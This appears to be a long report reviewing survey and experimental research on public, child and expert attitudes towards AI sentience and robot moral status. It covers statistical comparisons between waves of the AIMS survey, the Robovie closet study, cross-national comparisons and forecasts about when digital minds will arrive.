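| Belief or statement | 2021 | 2026 | Change (points) | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some current AI is sentient | 18% | 17% | −1 | ±2.9 |
| Sentient AIs should be treated with respect | 75% | 64% | −11 | ±3.5 |
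| There should be welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% | −8 | ±3.8 |
| There should be a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 58% | 69% | +11 | ±3.7 |
| Sentient AI will be harmful to humans | 69% | 82% | +13 | ±3.3 |

### Which changes are larger than chance

Suppose that exactly the same share of Americans held some view in 2021 and in 2026. Two samples would still give slightly different percentages, because each contains different people. The typical size of such a chance difference, called its standard error, depends on the two percentages (*p*) and the numbers of people asked (*n*):

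standard error = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

For the belief that some current AI is sentient, the standard error of the difference is √[0.18 × 0.82/1,232 + 0.17 × 0.83/1,344], or about 1.5 percentage points. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the margin of error is about 2.9 points. The observed fall of one point is well within that margin. The true share may have fallen by nearly four points, risen by nearly two, or stayed the same.

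For the statement about respect, the same calculation gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a margin of error of 3.5. The 11-point fall is about three times that margin, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The true fall was probably between 7.5 and 14.5 points.

The Sentience Institute gives a margin of error of about three points for its surveys, but that applies to a single percentage. A comparison between two waves includes the error from both, so a change may need to reach almost four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Support for a ban was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. Chance could roughly account for any one of these steps, but the full rise of 11 points is clearly real.

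These margins are slightly too narrow because they ignore weighting. If a sample has too few people from some group, researchers give that group's answers extra weight, which makes the result less precise because it depends more on fewer people. In 2024, the 1,099 weighted answers gave about the same precision as 1,023 unweighted ones. That widens a margin of 3.5 points to only about 3.6.

The "no opinion" answers could matter more, since they reduce the number of people behind each percentage. But even if half of each sample had expressed no opinion about respect, the margin for that change would be about five points, well below the 11-point fall. Small changes call for more caution because, with 86 questions, about four would appear to change by more than their margin even if nobody's opinion had changed. A journalist who searches the whole list will probably find a few such changes.

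### Respect without equality

In 2026, 85% of respondents wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Only 37% thought sentient AIs belonged in the moral circle, and 31% supported legal rights for them. Gault sometimes leaves out the word "sentient" when reporting these results, which makes them sound like opinions about ChatGPT, although respondents were supposed to imagine an AI that can feel.

Many people must have given answers that seem to conflict. If 64% think sentient AIs deserve respect and 85% want AI to be subservient, at least 49% must think both, assuming roughly the same people gave an opinion on each question. By the same reasoning, at least 27% supported respect but not a place in the moral circle.

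These views can be consistent. One respondent wrote that treating others, including AI, with respect "promotes a more responsible and compassionate society". Like Darling's case for protecting robots from cruelty, this reason is about the benefit to people, so agreement about respect can overstate concern for the machines themselves. Support for legal rights is a stricter measure in one way, because those rights would require people to give something up, but someone might care about a sentient AI's suffering and still think a lawsuit is the wrong remedy.

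Support for a ban is just as hard to interpret. Some people may support one out of concern for AI, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger did when he argued for a moratorium on research that could create artificial suffering. Others may support one because a machine with feelings seems dangerous or wrong to them. Support rose from 58% to 69% as perceived harm rose and concern for AI fell, so fear for humans is the more likely reason for most of the increase. The survey can't show how many people had each motive.

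### How 17% and 67% can both be right

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) found that two-thirds of 300 Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. In the AIMS survey the same year, 17% of respondents said that some current AI was sentient. Most of this gap comes from how the researchers counted the answers.

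Colombatto and Fleming's participants rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a later paper that uses the same scale, labels the ends "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and "clearly has conscious experiences". A third of Colombatto and Fleming's participants apparently chose 1. The other 67% includes every answer from 2 to 100, so a person who answered 2 counts the same as a person who answered 100.

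Some reports of the study left out this detail. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* said that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans". In a University of Waterloo statement, Colombatto herself described AI consciousness as "already a reality" for most of the public. The data support only the weaker claim that most participants would not rule it out completely. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, used the same scale, counted answers in much the same way, and reported a figure of 74%.

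A low number on this scale is also ambiguous. Someone who answers 20 may think there is a 20% chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious, or may be certain that it is slightly conscious.

In 2024, 17% of respondents answered "yes" to the AIMS question, 45% "no" and 38% "not sure". So 55% did not deny that sentient AI already exists, which is much closer than 17% to the 67% in Colombatto and Fleming's survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for a probability instead. In May 2024, the median answer from the US public was a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience. At least a quarter of respondents answered 0%, and at least a quarter answered 25% or more. A person who gives a 5% chance would count as attributing some consciousness in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS.

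The remaining difference may come from the words "conscious" and "sentient". Dreksler's team suspect that people become more sceptical when a question emphasises pleasure and pain. It is easier to imagine a program with a camera having some experience of seeing than being miserable. If they are right, surveys about consciousness will tend to give higher figures than surveys about sentience, even when the same people answer both.

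### What AI researchers think

Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published in leading machine learning outlets in 2022. The public sample started with 838 US adults, and 825 remained after an attention check. Both groups read that subjective experience means experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling.

The researchers were more doubtful than the public about existing systems, giving a median probability of 1%. But the two groups' moral views were mostly similar. The table gives the percentages of respondents who agreed that an AI should have various protections and duties, assuming they were confident it had subjective experience.

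| An AI with subjective experience should ... | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Be cared for and protected like a pet | 55% | 48% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| Have "computing rights", such as access to energy and updates | 49% | 35% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
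| Be free from the control of others | 33% | 29% |

Both groups were much more willing to give such an AI duties than protections, and more willing to protect it than to free it. This may partly reflect self-interest, since an AI's duty to treat others well protects people without placing any burden on them.

The researchers appear to favour legal protection more than the public does, but this difference could be due to chance once we allow for the number of questions compared. The difference on computing rights was only just statistically significant after the same adjustment. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered each of these questions, so the margins of error are about five percentage points for the public and six for the researchers.

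Respondents to the survey also judged whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Support was much higher for AI with subjective experience than for AI without it, at 43% against 22% among the public and 46% against 12% among researchers. Even so, the public's support for protecting AI with subjective experience was far below its support for protecting animals (91%) and slightly below that for business corporations (49%).

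Martínez and Winter (2021) found a similar order in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 1,061 people about legal protection for nine groups, including AI that can feel pleasure or pain. Participants gave only corporations a lower rating for how much protection they should have. About a third of participants supported legal personhood for sentient AI in at least some cases, and about a third supported a right to bring lawsuits. Both figures were the lowest for any group. The 48% in Dreksler's survey is probably higher because protection from mistreatment is a milder proposal than personhood, and people can support it even for animals, which don't bring lawsuits.

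The two groups disagreed more about which jobs require subjective experience. Sixty-eight per cent of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist as well as a skilled human does, compared with 43% of the researchers. For being a fair judge, the figures were 61% and 33%. People who think a job requires subjective experience could come to see feelings in machines as the machines get better at it. But chatbots became far more capable between 2021 and 2026 without any clear rise in the share of Americans who believe in sentient AI. People may change their minds about what a task requires once a machine can do it, or may think the machine still does it worse than a person.

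The public was also more likely than the researchers to think that the AI system's own opinion would be very or extremely important for deciding whether it had subjective experience (48% versus 34%). A company that trains its chatbot to deny or affirm having feelings could therefore influence many people's views on whether it has them.

Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation described the topic just as AI, so an interest in consciousness can't explain who started the survey. But the invitation offered the equivalent of $50, and researchers with little time or little need of the money may have been less likely to reply. The sample also covered published authors in general and was not designed to represent people who build the most advanced systems.

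Support for legal protection was lower in a smaller survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), which collected answers in 2025 from 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans. Among the researchers and developers, 42% strongly rejected the claim that AI would ever need protections like human rights, 17% rejected it less strongly and 21% were neutral, which leaves about 20% in favour. But a person could reject this claim because they think no AI will ever be conscious, and still support protection for one that was. Dreksler's question avoided this ambiguity by asking respondents to assume that the AI had subjective experience. Loakman and Lin also recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys, so their percentages are weak evidence about any wider population.

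### Online samples and representative ones

Dreksler's team recruited its sample of the public through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Many researchers who run scenario experiments on AI have also used it. Prolific offers a "representative sample" that matches the population in sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but the sample may still differ from the population in other ways.

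To find out how much this matters, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 people from Prolific in late 2024, at the same time as the usual wave. The differences between the two samples were statistically significant on 82% of the items.

| Answer in 2024 | Usual AIMS sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI does not exist yet | 45% | 64% |
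| Not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

The Prolific users also saw less mind in AI, had less moral concern for it and felt less threatened by it. They were more liberal, more often non-religious and had more experience with AI. Pauketat's team tried to explain the gaps in moral concern and perceived mind by such differences, but could not, so researchers can't remove these gaps by correcting for them. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern. Based on these characteristics, the Prolific users should have seen slightly more mind in AI than the usual sample did.

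Pauketat and colleagues treat the usual sample as more accurate. It matches the census on more characteristics, but its members have also volunteered to take surveys, and nobody knows the true answers. The usual sample scored higher on all six overall measures the team compared, including concern for AI and fear of it. One possible reason is that some respondents tend to agree with any statement they read. If this tendency is more common in the usual sample, its figures for respect, bans and harm may be somewhat too high.

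The comparison weakens claims about how common an opinion is, such as the percentage of Americans who think a machine could never feel, more than it weakens scenario experiments that used Prolific. In those experiments, random assignment still ensures a fair test between versions of a story, even if the participants are unusual.

### Why support for a ban ranged from 31% to 66% in one year

In May 2024, 31% of the public in Dreksler's survey agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Six months later, 66% of the AIMS sample supported a ban. Public opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in six months, and the published figures provide a rough explanation for the difference.

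About nine points of the gap come from the type of sample, since support was 57% when Prolific users answered the AIMS question. Another 12 or so come from how the percentage was calculated. Dreksler's 31% is a share of all respondents, including those who chose "neither agree nor disagree" (21%) or "I don't know" (7%). Among those who took a side, about 43% supported a ban.

That leaves a gap of about 14 points between two groups of Prolific users. Some of it may be chance, because fewer than 300 people took a side in Dreksler's survey. The rest probably comes from the questions. AIMS asked about "sentience", which may bring suffering to mind more than "subjective experience" does. Dreksler's respondents also judged seven statements, drawn at random from 14, about the risks of such systems and what governments and developers should do. Many of the statements proposed measures short of a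 ban. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to pass regulation now, and 85% wanted developers to put safeguards in place now. People who have just been able to ask for regulation may feel less need to support a ban.

The AI researchers were far more opposed to a government ban, with 15% in favour and 66% against. Both groups answered the same questions, so wording or counting can't explain this difference, as they could the gap between the two surveys of the public. The researchers may have learned something about the risks from their work, but a ban could also threaten that work.

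### Why moral concern may have fallen

The Sentience Institute attributes the fall in concern to fear. Pauketat argues that growing worry about harm makes people resist including sentient AI in the moral circle "as if they were already here". Perceived harm rose as concern fell, which fits this explanation, as does the conjoint experiment in which people cared most about AIs that behaved well towards humans. But fear doesn't always reduce concern, since fear and concern both rose when people read that the imaginary assistant Corion was autonomous.

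Alternatively, people may have become used to chatbots and now see them as tools. Respondents in 2026 saw less feeling in AI than those in 2023, and felt less socially connected to it. This roughly fits Heyselaar's idea that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. But growing used to chatbots can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of feeling people saw in AI only returned to its 2021 level and belief in sentient AI hardly changed, while support for respecting AI ended 11 points lower than in 2021. Something else must have reduced concern among people who saw about as much feeling in AI as before.

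In the 2024 survey data, people who read and watched more about AI tended to show more moral concern for it. The survey therefore gives little support to the simpler claim in the subtitle of Gault's article, that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it.

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, told Gault that AI was "no longer just science fiction" and had become a personal and political issue, mentioning low-quality AI content, data centres and lost jobs. On this account, people may be angry at companies and unwilling to say anything kind about their products, whatever they think a sentient machine would deserve. Respondents may also understand the same question differently now. In 2021, a respondent asked about respect for sentient AI could picture a friendly robot from a film and agree without any consequences. In 2026, the same person may think of a chatbot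 that a company wants them to rely on.

Another possible explanation is a change in who answers the survey. The Prolific comparison shows that recruiting respondents from a different source can move answers by six to nine points, nearly as much as they moved over five years. But if the mix of panels behind AIMS had shifted towards people like Prolific's, both concern and fear would have fallen, and fear rose. A decline in respondents' tendency to agree with every statement would also have lowered both, so it doesn't explain the results either. Some other change in the panels remains possible.

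More waves of the same kind would show the net change in opinion but not who changed, because each wave questions new people. An 11-point fall could mean that 11% of Americans stopped thinking sentient AI deserves respect, or that 25% stopped and 14% started. The survey also cannot show whether the people who became more afraid are the same people who became less concerned.

Researchers could survey the same people every year to see whether fear rises before concern falls. Even then, a third factor, such as losing a job, might cause both. To address that problem, researchers could randomly assign people to read about AI's harms, its lack of feelings or something unrelated, and then ask all of them the AIMS questions about respect and welfare. Hou and colleagues ran an experiment with articles about AI's dangers, but they did not ask participants what a sentient AI would deserve.

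## Differences by age, person and country

The AIMS survey covers only adults in the United States. Children may see robots differently, since many talk to their toys as if the toys could hear. Adults also disagree about machines. A common claim is that Japanese people see minds in robots more readily than other people do.

### A robot put in a closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children, 30 each aged nine, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot called Robovie. Robovie shook hands, talked about the coral in an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. A hidden operator controlled the robot. When an interviewer later mentioned another child who suspected this, 81% said that child was wrong.

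After about 15 minutes, an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and told it to go into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings by calling it "just a robot", and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway. An interviewer then questioned each child for 50 minutes.

| Child's answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
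|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Robovie should be paid for its work | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

About half the children thought it was wrong to put Robovie, the robot, in a closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% would not choose yes or no. One said, "He's like, he's half living, half not."

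A child might object to putting Robovie in the closet only because it broke the rules of the game. Kahn's team therefore also applied a stricter standard, counting only children who called the act wrong, said it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and gave a reason to do with fairness or harm. For Robovie, 31% of children met this standard, compared with 74% for a person.

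The interviewer also asked the children to imagine aliens arriving on an Earth that had robots but no people, so a child could not object on behalf of a human owner. In this version, 79% said it would be wrong to crush Robovie for recycling, and 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell the robots, though only 11% had said that a person could not sell Robovie. Some children may have been objecting to theft, because they felt that the aliens had no right to things they had merely found. The interviewer also worded the two questions about selling differently, asking whether a person *can* sell the robot but whether it was *all right* for the aliens to do so.

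The 60% of children who thought Robovie had feelings had just heard it complain that its feelings were hurt. The study had no comparison group in which the robot went into the closet without protesting, so we can't tell how much of the figure depends on the protest.

The children may also have been pretending, as they do with dolls. Kahn's team considers this unlikely, partly because its member Rachel Severson had tested the idea in 2010. She asked children aged seven and ten whether they had to pretend that Pleo, the robot dinosaur, could feel. Children's answers revealed pretence about a stuffed dog, but those who attributed feelings or moral standing to Pleo were not pretending.

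### From early childhood to adulthood

On 14 moral questions about the robot Robovie, the 15-year-olds gave an average of 5.6 answers in its favour, compared with 8.6 for the younger children. The study included no adults, so teenagers might be the most sceptical age group.

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, compared children with adults. They told 116 children aged four to 13 about a boy who pushed someone over and called him names. The victim was another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. A group of 156 US adults answered the same questions online. The table gives average ratings from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

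| Rating | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hurt by what happened | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults saw barely more feeling in the robot than in the bear. Children saw much more feeling in the robot than adults did, but they rated the bear as hurt nearly as much as the robot, so their hurt rating is weaker evidence that they thought the robot could feel. Perhaps some of the children were playing along with the story or tended to answer "yes".

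In a further experiment, 148 children aged five to ten judged all three victims. Older children saw less feeling in the robot compared with the boy, and found it more acceptable to mistreat the robot. Perceived experience predicted these moral judgments better than perceived agency, much as it does among adults.

Reinecke's team also tested whether children would give something up for a robot. They gave 151 children four tokens at a time to exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a bear or a rock. Older children gave the robot less, relative to the boy, than younger children did. Gifts to the bear fell about as steeply with age, and gifts to the rock fell more steeply, so most of this decline seems to apply to objects in general. Some children gave tokens even to the rock, and an experimenter was watching, so a gift is weak evidence that a child thinks the recipient matters morally.

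Concern for robots doesn't always fall with age. Sommer and colleagues (2019) asked children aged four to ten about harming various things by putting a box over them. The children thought robots deserved better treatment than ordinary objects but worse than living things. Older children found it more acceptable to harm objects and animal-like robots, but they were no less concerned about humanoid robots. Reinecke's robot was also humanoid, so its shape can't explain the different results. The type of harm might explain them, since putting a box over something is milder than pushing it over.

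Children also show some concern for machines that look nothing like a person. In *The minds of machines* (2023), 127 children aged four to 11 answered questions about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. They attributed more thoughts and emotions to Alexa. But they thought it wrong to hit or yell at either machine, according to Duke University's *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter than Roomba, But Say Both Deserve Kindness*. A child who says this may be thinking of the machine, its owner or a rule against hitting things.

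### Movement and children's reasons

A machine that moves by itself may seem more alive. In *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior*, Chernyak and Gary (2014) linked whether a robot dog moved autonomously to children's concern for it and helpfulness towards it. *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, apparently drawing on their fuller 2016 report, describes children as more likely to say that an autonomous robot could feel upset.

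The effect may not extend to blame. Macko (2024), in *A New Frontier of Responsibility*, showed children a video in which a robot harmed its human partner, and found that they judged an autonomous robot much as they judged one that a person controlled. Three-year-olds attributed more psychological and social traits to the robot than five-year-olds did, so scepticism may begin to grow very early. Children also seem to look for different signs of life as they get older. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, showed videos of humanoid robots to 120 children aged three to five. The four-year-olds considered the robots' ability to move about when deciding whether the robots were alive, but the pattern differed by age.

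Children may have different reasons for treating a machine well than for treating a person well. *Empathy or Utility* studied 80 children aged four to eight who made up stories with either a human or an AI partner. The children believed they should treat both kinds of partner morally. Empathy for the partner's needs and feelings moved them to treat the human well, while their reasons for treating the AI well had more to do with its usefulness.

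In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar difference among Chinese preschoolers, using dilemmas in which a vehicle was about to hit one group or another. When the characters had kept or broken social rules, such as queuing, the children judged rescuing humans about as appropriate as rescuing robots. When the characters had behaved morally or immorally, the children thought it more appropriate to save a bad human than a bad robot, but judged saving good humans and good robots similarly. The difference between the social-rule and moral situations was not statistically significant, and Zeng's team calls it only suggestive. Humans and robots also appeared in separate dilemmas, so the children never had to choose between them.

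### Growing up or growing up at a particular time

In each of these studies, the older children were also born earlier. Kahn's team met its participants in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, so the nine-year-olds were born in about 1998 and the 15-year-olds in about 1992. The younger children may have attributed more to Robovie because of their age, or because they had grown up with more talking toys and computers. If the second explanation is right, they might have kept their views as adults.

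Two findings favour development as the main explanation. More than a decade after the Robovie sessions, Reinecke's team again found that older children were more sceptical, even though their ten-year-olds had grown up with far more interactive technology than Kahn's 15-year-olds. Older children also saw less mind in the toy bear and the rock, which is even better evidence because such objects have changed little from one generation to the next.

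However, perceived feeling declined more steeply for the robot than for the bear or the rock. Experience with technology could explain some of that difference. So could the fact that younger children rated the robot higher than the other two, which left more room for its ratings to fall.

Children now talk to software that can do much of what required a hidden operator in 2007. With this familiarity, they may see more in machines, or they may learn sooner how machines fail. Repeating the Robovie script today would show whether nine-year-olds now answer differently. Researchers could also re-interview the original participants, who are now roughly 28 to 34. If most of them no longer think a robot like Robovie has feelings, researchers couldn't be sure whether age or twenty years of new technology had changed their minds. To separate the two, they would need to follow several groups of children,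 born in different years, as they grow up.

### Which adults favour rights for robots

Adults of the same age and country still disagree widely, and psychologists have tried to explain this by personality. In a 2021 overview, Pauketat writes that people who readily see human qualities in nonhuman things tend to give those things more moral consideration. People who prefer a society in which some groups dominate others (*social dominance orientation*) tend to give less to outsiders. Pauketat also describes *substratism*, prejudice against beings because of what they are made of, which is analogous to prejudice against other species.

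Much of this evidence comes from research on animals and human outsiders. Pauketat says only that substratism seems likely to make people exclude artificial entities from moral concern, as prejudice against other species does with animals. Using substratism as a predictor is also nearly circular, since someone who agrees that artificial beings matter less because they are artificial has almost stated the moral view the researcher wants to explain.

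De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022), in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, looked for types of people instead of single traits. They surveyed 439 people from the United States, the European Union and Asia about 20 possible rights, 21 reasons for granting rights, and the capacities that future robots might have. Based on the answers, the rights fell into two sets. One covers mainly what a robot needs to function, such as energy and updates, along with protection from abuse. The other covers social and political rights, such as voting and owning property. De Graaf's team then used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and settled on three groups. The table shows each group's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

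| Average rating | Most favourable group (99 people) | Middle group (245) | Sceptical group (93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will have feelings | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |
| Robots will interact well with the world | 6.35 | 5.75 | 5.23 |
| Support for energy, updates and similar rights | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Support for social and political rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

Even the most favourable group was, on average, undecided about whether robots would ever have feelings. Americans were more common than chance would predict in the most favourable group, Asians in the middle group, and Europeans and people over 55 in the sceptical group. Gender, working in computing, and knowledge of robots made no clear difference to which group people were in.

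De Graaf and colleagues describe the groups as holding different views of what robots are. But the groups come in the same order on every measure, so they may be three parts of a single range from enthusiasm to scepticism. Cluster analysis will divide people into groups even when their opinions vary smoothly. The same order would also appear if some people tended to give higher ratings whatever the question.

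Within the middle group, people who thought robots would have feelings were more willing to grant them social and political rights. This belief explained 19% of the variation in that group's answers, a much larger share than sentience or autonomy explained in the experiments about the imaginary assistant Corion. The two figures measure different things, though, because the 19% reflects how closely people's two opinions were related, while the Corion experiments tested how much reading a page of text changed an opinion.

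### Reasons people rate and reasons they give

De Graaf's participants also rated how convincing they found 21 reasons for granting rights to robots, such as the ability to feel pain, use language or move around. The reasons again fell into two main sets. Those connected with compassion, such as pain, feelings and a conscience, averaged 4.62 out of 7, while those connected mainly with cognition, such as language, learning and memory, averaged 3.73. People tended to find a capacity to suffer more convincing than intelligence, even though they doubted that robots would be able to suffer.

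These are reactions to a list of reasons, and a participant can find a reason convincing without having thought of it before. Open questions come closer to people's own thinking. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They also used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and asked the interviewees about those topics.

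The study describes its results in terms of *frames*, the ready-made interpretations people use to make sense of something new. The interviewees framed AI systems as anything from an ordinary software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion. They used frames to cope with the practical difficulties of keeping up with the news, explaining AI to colleagues and relatives, deciding who was responsible for its effects, and weighing competing goals.

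This suggests one reason why answers about machine minds vary so much with the question. An engineer may call a system a tool when discussing who should be held responsible for its mistakes, and describe what it "wants" when explaining it to a friend. The engineer may not have a settled belief in either description. But people who build and deploy AI know more about it than most people and have a professional interest in how others see it, so interviews with them are a poor guide to how the general public reasons. The viewers who commented on videos of robot abuse had no such connection to AI, and they gave quite different reasons, often about the attackers' character.

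### Comparisons between countries

De Graaf and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of cultures, with Americans the most generous to robots and Europeans the least. The survey included 200 Americans, but the most favourable group had only 99 members, so more than half of the Americans must have belonged to other groups. The differences within the country were therefore large.

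The samples differed in more than nationality. The Americans answered in April 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, and the Asian participants in May 2021 through Prolific. In the AIMS research, recruiting from Prolific instead of the usual panels changed many answers. The Asian sample was younger and better educated than the American one. The researchers also excluded people in Europe and Asia who did poorly on an English test, which removed 72 of the 172 Europeans recruited.

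Other comparisons have similar problems. The American and Polish surveys about ChatGPT's consciousness used the same scale but different samples, so the small gap between their results is weak evidence of a difference in national culture.

Researchers who compare countries also assume that people in each country mean similar things by having a mind. Weisman and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu which mental capacities various beings have. *What the mind is* (Malle, 2021), a commentary on that work, reports that people in all five countries separated bodily sensations, such as hunger, from cognition, such as remembering. Emotions formed a third category only in some countries.

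Questions about whether a robot can remember or feel hungry are therefore likely to work fairly well across countries. Questions about love or sadness are riskier, because people may group these feelings with the body in one country and with thinking in another. Two societies that both distinguish hunger from memory can still disagree about whether a robot has either.

### Do Japanese people see more mind in robots?

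The surveys give little support to the claim that the Japanese readily see minds in robots, though the funerals for AIBO robot dogs seem to fit it. Writers who make the claim often point to Shinto, which recognises spirits in natural things, or to the friendly robots of Japanese comics.

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in several countries in 2007. As De Graaf's team summarises the results, Americans were the most positive, followed by the Japanese and then Europeans. In 2008, Karl MacDorman and colleagues asked whether Japan really has robot mania. They compared Japan and the United States using direct questions and implicit measures, which infer attitudes without relying on what people say about them, and found no strong cultural differences.

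Nakada's surveys on robot rights also don't support the claim that Japanese people are especially fond of robots, since Chinese and Thai respondents seemed more favourable than Japanese ones. Children in an Osaka shopping complex kicked a robot despite this supposed national fondness.

None of these studies directly tests the claim that the Japanese see more mind in robots, because they measured attitudes, views on rights, or behaviour. A person can like robots and consider them mindless, or dislike them because they seem to have minds. Takahashi's team did ask 500 people in Japan about robots' mental capacities, but had no matching group in another country. De Graaf's Asian sample can't settle the question either, because 124 of its 142 members grew up in China, South Korea or Singapore. A proper test would show the same robots to representative samples in Japan and elsewhere, and ask about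 specific capacities such as pain and planning. It should also ask about other things, such as a dog and a rock, because people in some countries use the ends of a rating scale more freely than people in others. Without such a test, the claim about mind remains unproven. The related claim that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots looks doubtful.

### Where the participants live

Nearly all the evidence on how people see machines comes from the United States, Europe and East Asia. The only long series of surveys on sentient AI is American, as are most of the large scenario experiments. The American sample made up 46% of De Graaf's participants, the Asian sample 32% and the European sample 22%.

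Research on children is at least as narrow. Kahn's participants lived in Seattle, and Reinecke's lived in the United States and Canada. The children asked about Alexa and Roomba came from the northeastern United States, and 75% of them were White. Zeng's first study had 36 children from one kindergarten in Changsha, China.

Very few studies cover Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Weisman's work in Ghana and Vanuatu is a rare exception to the usual choice of countries, but it was mainly about how people understand minds in general. People in these regions may well also tend to see machines as more capable of planning than of feeling, since this tendency has appeared in both American and Japanese samples. Percentages for or against robot rights are much less likely to carry over, because they already vary so much within one country depending on the question's wording and the sample.

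## Expert forecasts and historical comparisons

Nobody can yet observe how a society deals with sentient artificial entities, because people don't agree that any existing artificial entity is sentient. Researchers instead ask well-informed people for predictions or look for similar cases in the past. Both methods can suggest what to look out for, but they can't replace data.

### Who made the forecasts

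In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems, including AI systems and brain simulations, that are capable of subjective experience. Participants had to ignore any system whose capacity to be helped or harmed was far below a typical human's, so a program with the feelings of a mouse would not count.

Eighteen participants specialised in digital minds, 18 in AI research or policy, and 20 in philosophy, cognitive science or another academic field. Seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited the participants through research groups, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by approaching people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare.

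People who choose to work on digital minds probably consider them more likely than most people do. Most participants also reported some connection to communities that take the idea seriously, such as AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. The participants included Jacy Reese Anthis and Janet Pauketat of the Sentience Institute, who also run the public opinion surveys.

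### When digital minds might arrive

The survey took place in February and March 2025. The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will eventually create one.

| Created by | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |
| 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
| 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |

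For 2040, the median was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few for firm conclusions, but they were the only group that makes predictions professionally. The overall median might well have been lower if the sample had included more of them.

Caviola told PRISM that AI researchers recruited from publication lists had given very similar answers, which he took as some evidence against a strong selection effect. But those researchers were estimating the probability of any AI with subjective experience, however slight. Participants in the digital minds survey gave similar probabilities for something harder to achieve, which suggests that they were more confident. However, the survey's definition also included brain simulations, which would raise their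 estimates.

Many participants lowered their estimates for later dates because they thought a catastrophe might end civilisation, or at least AI development, before anyone creates a digital mind.

A more basic problem is that nobody can score these forecasts. The first deadline, the end of 2025, has passed, and there is no accepted test of whether the participants who answered 0% were right.

### How the public might react

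For the questions about society, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They predicted the situation ten years after its creation. About a quarter of them skipped these questions. In the table, the spread is the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers.

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median | Mean | Spread (points) |
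|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% | 27.5 |
| Share who want basic protection from harm for them | 50% | 51.7% | 33.5 |
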